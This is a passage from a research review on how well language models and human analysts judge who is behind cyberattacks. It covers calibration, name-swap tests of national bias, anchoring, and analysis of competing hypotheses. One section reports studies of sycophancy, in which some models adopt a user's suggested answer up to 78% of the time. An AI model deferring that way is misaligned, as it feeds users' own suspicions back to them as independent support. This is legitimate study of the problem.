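Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, tested something closer to attribution itself. They used GPT-4o to reduce each of 30 threat reports, all published after the tested models' training data ended, to a list of techniques, indicators, malware, tools and dates. Their system, AURA, then searched 2,199 other reports for similar activity. A language model used the results to name a likely group and country, add a second candidate for each, and write a justification. There were more than 150 known groups to choose from, so random guessing would rarely succeed.

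With GPT-4o making the final judgment, AURA's first choice of group was right for 19 of the 30 reports (63%), and one of its top two was right for 22. It did better at naming the country, with its first choice right for 26 reports and one of its top two right for 28. Because the test had only 30 reports, the 63% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

The scoring is also generous. Rani and Shukla used pass@3, which counts an attribution as correct if the right group appears in any of three runs. A model with a 40% chance of naming the right group in one run would have a 78% chance of naming it at least once in three independent runs (1 − 0.6³ = 0.78). The real gain is smaller because runs of the same model on the same evidence are not independent. When the second candidate counts too, the model gets up to six guesses per report. The ministry's analyst could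 not use the answers this way without already knowing which guess was right.

Top-2 scoring also cannot reveal overclaiming. Suppose APT28 carried out an attack. One model gives APT29 51% and APT28 49%, while another gives them 95% and 5%. Both models get full credit because APT28 is among their top two answers, even though the second was seriously overconfident in the wrong group. A Brier score would penalize the second model more.

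AURA confused APT28 with APT29. Trend Micro, a security company, had attributed a set of attacks to APT28, but AURA ranked APT29 first and APT28 second. Its justification described APT29 as "known for targeting government, military, and energy sectors" and cited phishing and the use of stolen accounts. That description fits many groups, and the same text attributed similar methods and targets to APT28. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without instructions to check whether the evidence supported the named group, gave AURA's justifications an average of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness.

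Rani and Shukla regard the second candidate as a sign of robustness, and an analyst would rather see APT28 in second place than not at all. Both groups are Russian, so AURA had the right country, but its answer was too specific because the evidence supported "a Russian group" better than it supported APT29. AURA's first choice had the right country 26 times but the right group only 19 times.

### A test with misleading clues

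Newer models can state their confidence in words. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether that confidence falls when the clues are misleading. Like cyberattack attribution, the task required models to infer who was behind anonymous evidence, in this case exam answers. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, and the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Lee gave the three answers to six models in over a thousand sessions. In most of them, the models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state how sure they were.

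The misleading clues work rather like a false flag, although nobody planted them, because a model that judges by style will pick the wrong person. Random matching would get a third of the answers right.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
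| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

(The first two columns of figures come from sessions without any background information, while the correlations pool four versions of the task.)

Three models did about as well as chance but were 73 to 88% sure of their answers. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, but it was no surer when it was right than when it was wrong, like the analyst who gives 60% for every break-in at the ministry. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so a security team that had people check only the low-confidence answers would have tended to miss the errors.

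Lee describes the work as a case study, and the correlations deserve the most caution because the hundreds of runs repeat the same three texts. If a model is surest about the one text it always gets wrong, its correlation will be negative, and a different set of texts might reverse it. Lee also did not give the task to human judges, so it is unclear how well people would have done.

When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an open estimate, every model did much worse on the 17-year-old's answer. Claude Fable 5 was right only 26% of the time, even though an estimate within three years counted as correct. Models that choose an attacker from a short list, as in the test by Meng and colleagues, may also benefit from the list, because they can succeed by ruling out the other candidates.

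Background information also had a large effect. Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69% when Lee mentioned that the texts came from a community-college biology final. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 63% to 84% when Lee reminded it that writers adapt their style to their audience, but the same reminder made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

Lee revealed the true ages at the end of most sessions and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate model and the most confident. Like AURA's justifications, these explanations sounded thoughtful, but that didn't indicate how good the judgments were.

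### Harder questions, more overconfidence

The exam answers were chosen to be difficult, and difficulty affects confidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same effect in 11 models (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Across six sets of questions, none about attribution, the models were 88% confident on average but right only 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, which they got right 59% of the time, while most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

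The effect appears in people and models whenever confidence falls too little as cases get harder, whether or not vanity is involved. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% on easy cases to 50% on hard ones, but its confidence falls only from 85% to 75%. It will be underconfident by 5 percentage points on the easy cases and overconfident by 25 on the hard ones.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty of its questions without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could score each stated probability directly. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average of 34% when the true figure was about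 10%. For 20 years, they gave an average of 81% when the true figure was 92%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five in the study had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 versus 0.48).

This is encouraging, but the difficulty of LifeEval's questions is obvious, since guessing a date of death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20. In attribution, false evidence may hide the difficulty, as the forged record did in Olympic Destroyer. A reasoning model might well notice such a forgery, but LifeEval can't show whether it would.

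The hard-easy effect is also a reason to expect more overconfidence in real attribution than Mezzi and colleagues found when GPT-4o only had to extract a name from a finished report. Nobody has tested this prediction on the same cases with and without the report.

### Room for "unknown"

An analyst can label a set of intrusions as a numbered cluster without naming an attacker. Rani and Shukla defined AURA's answer as one of the known groups, so it has no such option. Meng and colleagues let models reply that they needed more context, but scored the choice of attacker by whether the model picked the right candidate from the list, so a model could not raise its score by declining to choose.

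Uncertain answers are also hard to score in tests on other subjects. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model answered "maybe" or said it wasn't sure, because they had not planned how to score them. In Lee's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to assign any ages in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. GPT-4o, from the same company, never refused. Lee left the refusals out of the accuracy figures, so they neither raised nor lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The refusals may show reluctance to guess personal details more than doubt about the evidence, since 12 of the 15 came after Lee had mentioned the college exam.

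A direct test of overclaiming would include case files with too little evidence to name anyone, where the correct answer would be "unknown actor". It would also need a rule for how much credit an abstention earns, since a model that always abstained would never be wrong.

### Will better models solve the problem?

There is a good argument that overconfidence will stop being a problem as models become more accurate. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so a model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point. Models have improved quickly, and their calibration seems to be improving too. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy in Lee's test rose from 25% to 63% while average confidence fell from 86% to 64%, which narrowed the gap from about 61 points to about 1. On this view, later models have already largely overcome the overconfidence found in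 GPT-4o.

Old results are a poor guide to current models, so the figures from Mezzi and colleagues shouldn't be quoted as if they applied to a model released in 2026. But a newer model isn't always better. DeepSeek V4 is about two years newer than GPT-4o and did no better in Lee's test on either accuracy or confidence.

High average accuracy can also hide overconfidence in the cases that matter most. Suppose a model investigates 100 break-ins at the ministry and states 95% confidence in every attribution. Ninety are ordinary, and it gets 89 of them right. The other ten are false flags, and it gets four right. Overall, it is right 93% of the time and overconfident by only two points. But it is overconfident by 55 points on the false flags, which gives an attacker who knows this a strong reason to plant evidence.

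The main difficulty is that accuracy depends on the evidence as well as the model. On LifeEval, which involves predicting a stranger's age at death, even a perfect forecaster would score only 57%. Nearly all the models scored 53 to 55%, but their average confidence ranged from 50 to 80%. Claude Haiku 3 and OpenAI's o3 were almost equally accurate, at 53 and 54%, but Claude Haiku 3 was 80% confident and o3 was 54% confident.

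Attribution has similar limits. A more capable model could have found the forged record in Olympic Destroyer sooner and ruled out a false answer. But with only the malware as evidence, the best it could have done was to give no group a high probability.

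## Do models lean on what they already believe about countries?

Language models often judge the same policy or military act differently when the name of the country changes. This can be reasonable, because a state that has broken into a ministry many times is more likely to be behind a new break-in than one that never has. An analyst should therefore use a state's record as a prior, but it is an error to use the record again when interpreting the new clues.

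### Counting a record twice

Suppose the neighbour carried out three times as many past break-ins at the ministry as a rival state, and nobody else is a serious suspect. The prior odds that the neighbour was behind the latest break-in are then 3 to 1. The traces found are twice as likely if the neighbour was responsible as if the rival was, which doubles the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

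Now suppose the analyst already expects the neighbour to be responsible and so reads ambiguous log entries as typical of the neighbour. The evidence seems three times stronger than it is, and the odds come out at 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 to 1, or about 95%. The judgment moves from "very likely" to the edge of "almost certain" without any new information.

This error is known as double updating. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, found signs of it in people who had to decide which of two causes had produced an effect, when one cause had a stronger record of producing it. Attribution with two suspects has the same structure. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model people who interpret an ambiguous signal in light of their beliefs, then count that interpretation as evidence. Two people who see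 the same signals can therefore end up disagreeing more. Suppose one analyst favours the neighbour by 3 to 1 and another favours the rival by 3 to 1. A clue that fits both suspects equally should leave each analyst 75% confident in their own suspect, but if each reads it as 3 to 1 evidence for that suspect, their confidence rises to 90%.

### The name-swap test

A tester can look for double counting by swapping the names in a case file and leaving the evidence unchanged. Suppose the file describes two suspects and states that the traces are twice as likely if suspect 1 did it. In one version, suspect 1 is the neighbour and suspect 2 is the rival, and in the other the names are reversed. In each case, the model gives the probability that suspect 1 did it.

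Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the evidence = log prior odds + log weight of the evidence

The evidence has the same weight in both versions, so it cancels when the tester subtracts the log-odds of one answer from those of the other. The result should equal the difference between the two log prior odds. The tester finds the priors by asking the same questions without the evidence.

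| How the model reasons | Suspect 1 is the neighbour | Suspect 1 is the rival | Move in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone, no evidence in the file | 75% | 25% | 2.20 |
| Counts the record once | 86% | 40% | 2.20 |
| Counts the record twice | 95% | 18% | 4.39 |
| Ignores the record | 67% | 67% | 0 |

The test needs log-odds because differences in percentage points are misleading. The gap is 50 points in the first row and 46 in the second, although the names have exactly the same influence in both. The model in the last row would pass many fairness tests because the name doesn't affect its answer, but its answer also doesn't reflect a useful record.

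The test only works if each clue is equally strong evidence against either suspect. Comments in the neighbour's language are stronger evidence against the neighbour than against the rival, so a model is right to weigh them differently after the swap. Real case files contain many such clues, so a tester has to remove them or state how often each suspect leaves each trace. The test also doesn't check whether the prior is correct. A model that wrongly starts at 30 to 1 will pass if it counts that prior only once.

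Double counting should also show up across many cases. If a reasoner handles evidence properly, its prior alone does not predict the direction of its next update. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by measuring the slope of a line relating updates to priors. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. The test requires no answer key, which is a great advantage in attribution, but a model with underconfident priors will also produce a positive slope, even if it counts the evidence only once.

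Some evidence suggests that models do not cling to their priors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a corrected version of the measure to models searching for good biochemical candidates. The correction is needed because, when the tester's estimate of a prior is too high by chance, the next update looks too low. The models were not entrenched and seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step. However, models may update beliefs about countries such as Russia differently from beliefs about molecules.

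### The same text under another flag

Five studies of how models treat countries measured approval, justification, blame or expected votes, but none tested whether models could identify an unknown attacker from the traces left behind. The closest evidence from attribution itself is about groups rather than countries. Meng and colleagues warn that models may link two groups merely because reports mention them together.

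In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) wrote two bland policies, a shared customs platform and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. One sentence in each version named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as the policy's supporter. Four models rated each version ten times from 0 to 100, first with a number alone and then with a short justification. Policies supported by the EU scored close to those supported by the US throughout.

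| Model | US | China | Russia | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek's scores seemed even-handed when it gave only numbers, but its score for Russia's policy fell by 33 points when it also had to explain its answer, whereas Gemini's judgments became milder. An audit that collected only numbers would have found no bias in DeepSeek. This matters for intelligence analysis because assessments always include reasons.

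Some of these penalties may be sensible. When Claude gave only a number, it scored the customs platform 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and 1 point lower with Russian support. For the cyber platform, these penalties were 19 and 28 points larger. A state that hacks its neighbours would benefit from reading their incident reports, and Chupilkin concedes that trust in a sponsor can affect whether a policy will work. The experiment can't separate this legitimate use of a country's record from double counting, because nobody can calculate how much the sponsor's name should change the score. It also covered only two policies, and running the same text ten times doesn't show how a model would treat a third policy.

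In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) came closer to the name-swap test. They wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law, and reversed the roles of two countries in each. In one, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single militant. Seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) classified the act, rated its severity, or argued for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each model's answers to the two versions and scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 15.

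Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful pairs such as Sweden and Norway. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The raw unevenness scores were higher, around 3 to 5, but much of that was noise. Rewording only the opening line changed the answers by 2.54 points on average, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries in the same scenarios.

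Attribution, one of the five components of the score, rose by 0.25 points on a scale of 0 to 3 for the countries in conflict or tension. In this study, attribution means how plainly the answer assigns responsibility, as in "forces committed" against "violations occurred". The scenario already states who dropped the bomb, so this is a measure of blame. The judging model agreed with human readers less on this component than on any other.

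The most revealing differences arose when a model disputed the scenario. Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed Yemenis, but when the roles were reversed it objected that Yemen's forces lack the capacity to drop such bombs. In 22% of the country pairs in conflict or tension, the smaller Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario for one country but not the other. Such objections reflect prior beliefs, which may be correct. Telling the models to assume the facts were accurate lowered Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness by about a point. An analyst would want to be told that a suspect lacked the means, as long as the model didn't also discount the traces for that reason.

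The judge might also have had views about countries, so the researchers hid the names from it, though the tested models still saw them. This hardly changed the scores, which fell by only 0.20 points more when real names were hidden than when invented ones were. It had more effect on which country came out better. Among pairs with a clear direction, the judge found that the US was treated better in 79% when it could see the names, but in 54% when it couldn't. The evidence that models treat countries unevenly is therefore stronger than the evidence about which countries they favour.

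### Where the leanings come from

Many researchers assume that models absorb national bias from the text they learn to predict. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat versions their makers produced by post-training. All were small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries and chose which side had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent measured the probability of each answer and reversed both the roles and the question to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

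Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had almost no preference (−0.15 log-odds for China). Afterwards it favoured China by about 18 to 1 (+2.91 log-odds). In six of the seven model families, preferences shifted towards the maker's side, with Western models moving against China and Chinese models towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Six out of seven is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also used the size of the changes gave p = 0.032. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

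The best reason to think that models draw on more than a country's record comes from tests with invented names. Among eight fictional countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland. Neither country has a history, so a past record can't explain the preference.

Qwen's lean towards China was less stable than it appears from the headline figure. When the model had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the lean fell to +0.84 and its actual choices came out almost even. The base models may also have had leanings that didn't show up in their multiple-choice answers. Finally, the models had to choose who was justified, not who was responsible. A model might pick China as the justified side in a border clash and still name it as the probable source of a cyberattack. These figures are therefore a weak basis for predicting attribution errors in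 much larger models.

### Asking for neutrality

Telling a model to be fair can weaken its leanings but does not remove them, and sometimes it has almost no effect. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its lean on the main question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models 109 historical events, each with two opposing national accounts, and asked which account was correct. GPT-4o mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time. When also asked to avoid bias and stereotypes, it chose the American account 83% of the time.

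They also labelled each account with its country and then swapped the labels. A model that relied only on the label would have kept choosing the same country, while one that relied only on content would have kept choosing the same text. GPT-4o mini did neither consistently. Before the swap, it chose the account labelled American 71% of the time. After the swap, it chose neither country more than 31% of the time and called both accounts wrong in 43% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick called both wrong in 76% of cases after the swap.

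Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused. The models may equally have detected that an American defence of a Chinese position is odd. The same problem arose with the Yemeni bombers. Swapping names in a famous case creates a false story, so the model's response reflects both the falsehood and any bias about the countries. A name-swap test for attribution would need invented intrusions that either suspect could plausibly have carried out.

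### Bias as distance from the record

All four studies treat equal verdicts, at least roughly, as the unbiased result. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, reject this standard for international relations. They argue that states behave differently from one another, so a model is biased towards a country to the extent that its picture of that country differs from the country's actual conduct. They compared four older or smaller models with 722 UN Security Council records.

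The clearest comparison used 66 draft Security Council resolutions that had failed. Each model voted as the representative of a permanent member, and the researchers compared its vote with the real one. All four models made the US, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than they had been. GPT-4o mini made China and Russia far more opposed than they had been, while the other three models made China slightly less opposed. These are errors in the models' prior beliefs about the countries, which the name-swap test would miss.

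Another of their tests is the closest to attribution in the five studies. The researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed each of them, and asked which member it most likely was. Mistral Small named Russia in about 89% of cases, Llama 3.3 in 68% and Qwen3 in 54%. GPT-4o mini named the US in 60% and Russia in 37%. The models almost never named Britain.

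Choi and colleagues count every such answer as bias, because nobody vetoed these resolutions. This fits poorly with their own definition. Once the question states that somebody cast a veto, a sensible answer depends on who tends to oppose resolutions, and by the paper's scoring of votes, either Russia or the US comes last in each of its fifteen subject categories. Counting how often a model names each country also exaggerates its prior, since a model that gave Russia 50% and the US 40% every time would name Russia every time.

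The two definitions fit different steps of an attribution. A model's prior about a country should match that country's record, as Choi and colleagues want, and the model should interpret evidence the same way for every country, as the other studies assume. Matching the record is harder for cyberattacks than for votes because public attributions are selective and often copied.

### When the first suggestion sticks

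A model can also acquire a starting point from the question. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that someone has mentioned first, even a random one. Researchers usually measure it with an index:

anchoring index = (answer after high number − answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

Suppose an analyst asks whether the chance that the neighbour did it is above or below 80%, and the model gives an estimate of 60%. When the question uses 20% instead, the model's estimate is 48%. The index is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the numbers in the questions, which is 12/60, or 0.2. It would be 0 if those numbers had no effect on the estimates, and 1 if the estimates matched them.

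Plainly irrelevant numbers often have little effect on recent models' answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions along with a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The number barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the small Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of 0.95. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.04 to 0.20.

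Much of this resistance may come from memorized answers. GPT-6.1 Sol had memorized so many of them that Jhang treated its anchoring results as only descriptive. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. People score about 0.49. Attribution resembles the invented quantities in that the model can't recall the answer, but a case file contains evidence. For an invented quantity, the suggested number may be the only information available, so repeating it is fairly reasonable. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be the best guide to attribution, but the study did not include any.

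Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that Llama and Qwen models were less prone to anchoring when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. This complicates calibration, because a model that is properly unsure about a thin case file may be swayed more by a stray figure than an overconfident model would be.

In practice, an analyst is more likely to be given a colleague's first estimate than a random number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that graded work after seeing an earlier score. Seven models' scores shifted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifted most in absolute terms, by 0.71 points. The prompts also presented the task as a revision, so the earlier score alone may not explain the whole shift. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports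 that none of the remedies tested removed anchoring and that reasoning before answering helped most.

Models do not seem to grow more certain when they build on their own earlier answers. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell slightly over five turns, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed flat.

### The analyst's own suspicion

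An analyst who writes "I think this was the neighbour, do you agree?" is suggesting an answer to the model. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured it by adding a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In one comparison, half the suggestions corrected a mistake the model would have made, and half contradicted a right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%.

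Sonnet 5 was too easily persuaded, while Opus 5 was hard to persuade even with good reason. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy had the same drawback, because the less a model followed the user, the less it followed reliable sources. The models deferred about as much when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, so flattery does not seem to be the main cause. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

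Sometimes the analyst's opinion is evidence, because the analyst knows something that is not in the file. If not, asking the model can make the analyst count the same suspicion twice. Suppose the analyst thinks the neighbour is 75% likely to be responsible and says so, and the model then answers 75% when it would otherwise have said 50%. If the analyst treats this as an independent opinion worth 3:1, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formally describes how the model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user takes them as new support for it. In the mathematical model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a user who reasons perfectly can still become confident of something false, even when they know the chatbot may be sycophantic.

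Deferring to a user's opinion can make a model's answer better or worse. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probabilities with the correct Bayesian ones. Deference added to the error when a model had already updated too much on the evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had updated too little. The reduction was luck, since the user's opinion happened to push in the same direction as the evidence.

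An analyst can avoid much of the problem by asking for an estimate before mentioning a suspect. If the suspicion rests on something missing from the file, such as an informant's report, adding the report is better than stating the suspicion, because the model can then weigh the report once, as evidence.

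## Does analysis of competing hypotheses help human analysts?

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) probably does not help much, at least when a single analyst has to judge how likely each explanation is. It is among the best-known procedures that intelligence agencies teach to guard against errors of reasoning. In the trials that scored analysts' probabilities, ACH did not make those probabilities more accurate, although it helped analysts recognise which clues mattered. None of the trials asked people to work out who was behind a cyberattack, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution.

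### Where the technique came from

An analyst who settles on a suspect early may look for evidence that supports the suspicion and explain away the rest. This is confirmation bias, which is often blamed for the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Structured analytic techniques are meant to prevent such errors by making analysts follow a fixed written procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out one such technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

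These techniques were optional for analysts until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq. A 2004 US reform law then required agencies to use them, and Britain made similar reforms, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

The agencies had little evidence that ACH worked. Heuer's own chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven". An official American handbook from 2009 also called it highly effective for large amounts of data, but the handbook cited no evidence, as Mandel and colleagues point out. In an early experiment in 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis*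 (2006).

### The eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, give the steps as a British intelligence organisation taught them:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Go along each row and rate the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable.
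4. Delete the rows that do not help to separate the hypotheses, and add or merge hypotheses if necessary.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and why the others were rejected.
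8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

An item of evidence scores one point if it is inconsistent with a hypothesis, two if it is highly inconsistent, and none if it is consistent, however well it fits. Some versions adjust the points for the credibility of the source.

### The ministry's matrix

Suppose the foreign ministry's analyst suspects group A of the latest break-in and fills in this matrix:

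| Evidence | Group A | Group B | Another attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruders got in with a phishing email | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| They copied files on trade policy | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| They used a tool seen mostly in A's operations | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Police had arrested A's known members a week earlier | highly inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
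| Inconsistency score | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst looking for support for A would find it in three of the four rows. But the first two rows fit any attacker, so they give no reason to suspect A in particular, and step 4 deletes them. Deleting them is consistent with Bayes' rule, because evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis does not change the probabilities.

The matrix also requires the analyst to consider the arrests, which someone who already believed A was guilty might have passed over. The arrests put A in last place, but they don't rule it out, because A may have members the police don't know about. A single item of evidence seldom refutes a claim about a particular event, such as who broke into a ministry, the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

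### What the matrix leaves out

Now suppose that nobody was arrested and that the tool has leaked, so that A uses it in 60% of its operations, B in 50% and other attackers in 40%. Every cell in the matrix is now marked "consistent", so all three hypotheses score zero and ACH ranks them equally. Bayes' rule gives A 57%, B 28% and the others 15%.

Most of that difference comes from the priors. If the analyst had started with equal probabilities for all three, the leaked tool would have moved the probabilities only to 40%, 33% and 27%. The matrix loses this weak evidence by rounding it to "consistent", but its larger fault is that it has no dedicated place for the record of who has attacked the ministry before. The analyst could add that record as a row, but "consistent with A" scores nothing, so the row would favor A only if the analyst marked it as inconsistent with the other two.

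Because ACH ignores supporting evidence, it can also reverse the order of the suspects. Suppose four items of evidence strongly support A and one counts strongly against it, while four have almost no bearing on B and one counts mildly against it. ACH ranks B above A because B has one point against it and A has two.

The result also depends on where an analyst draws the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against one hypothesis and that three stronger items count against another. The first hypothesis scores five points for all of them. The second scores six if the analyst rates all three items as highly inconsistent, five if only two of them, and three if none. One analyst therefore favours the first hypothesis, one has a tie, and one favours the second, although they read the evidence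 in almost the same way. (The published text has the first and third of these results the wrong way round.)

ACH also does not define "consistent". The word could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, and these two probabilities can be very different. For example, Group A might use a certain tool in nearly all its operations but account for only a small share of the attacks in which the tool appears.

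### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to half a day of ACH training and told them to use it. The other half were trained after the experiment. Dhami and colleagues later studied the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report on a single trial.

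Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The instructions gave each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve features, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe. The task is simpler than attribution but has the same structure as the ministry's problem, with several suspects, unequal priors and clues that fit each suspect to a different degree. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that the man is from the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

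| | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between stated and correct probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked what would change if the evidence were wrong | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

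The ACH group's probabilities were worse by 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. A randomly chosen ACH user would do worse than a randomly chosen non-user 62% of the time. With only 50 people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the trial does not prove that ACH does harm. But any benefit is probably small, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.02 to a deterioration of 0.11.

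ACH users were much better than the other group at telling useful clues from useless ones, by about 1.6 standard deviations, as one would hope from a procedure that makes people compare each clue with every hypothesis. In the other group, analysts who judged the clues better also gave more accurate probabilities, but among ACH users this skill was hardly related to accuracy. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the crude scoring in step 5 discards what analysts have learned in the earlier steps. They had not predicted this pattern, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

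The task put ACH at a disadvantage because the technique ignores base rates. Someone who weighed the twelve clues perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have given Acanda 36% and Conda 33%. Acanda makes up only 5% of the population, and with tribe size included it was the least likely of the four. Tribes of equal size would have suited ACH better, but they would have made the task less like attribution, where some groups are far more active than others.

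The typical analyst in each group did worse than someone who gave every tribe a 25% chance, which would have produced an average gap of about 0.14. Much of the error arose because the analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, although only one tribe could be correct.

### Do other trials agree?

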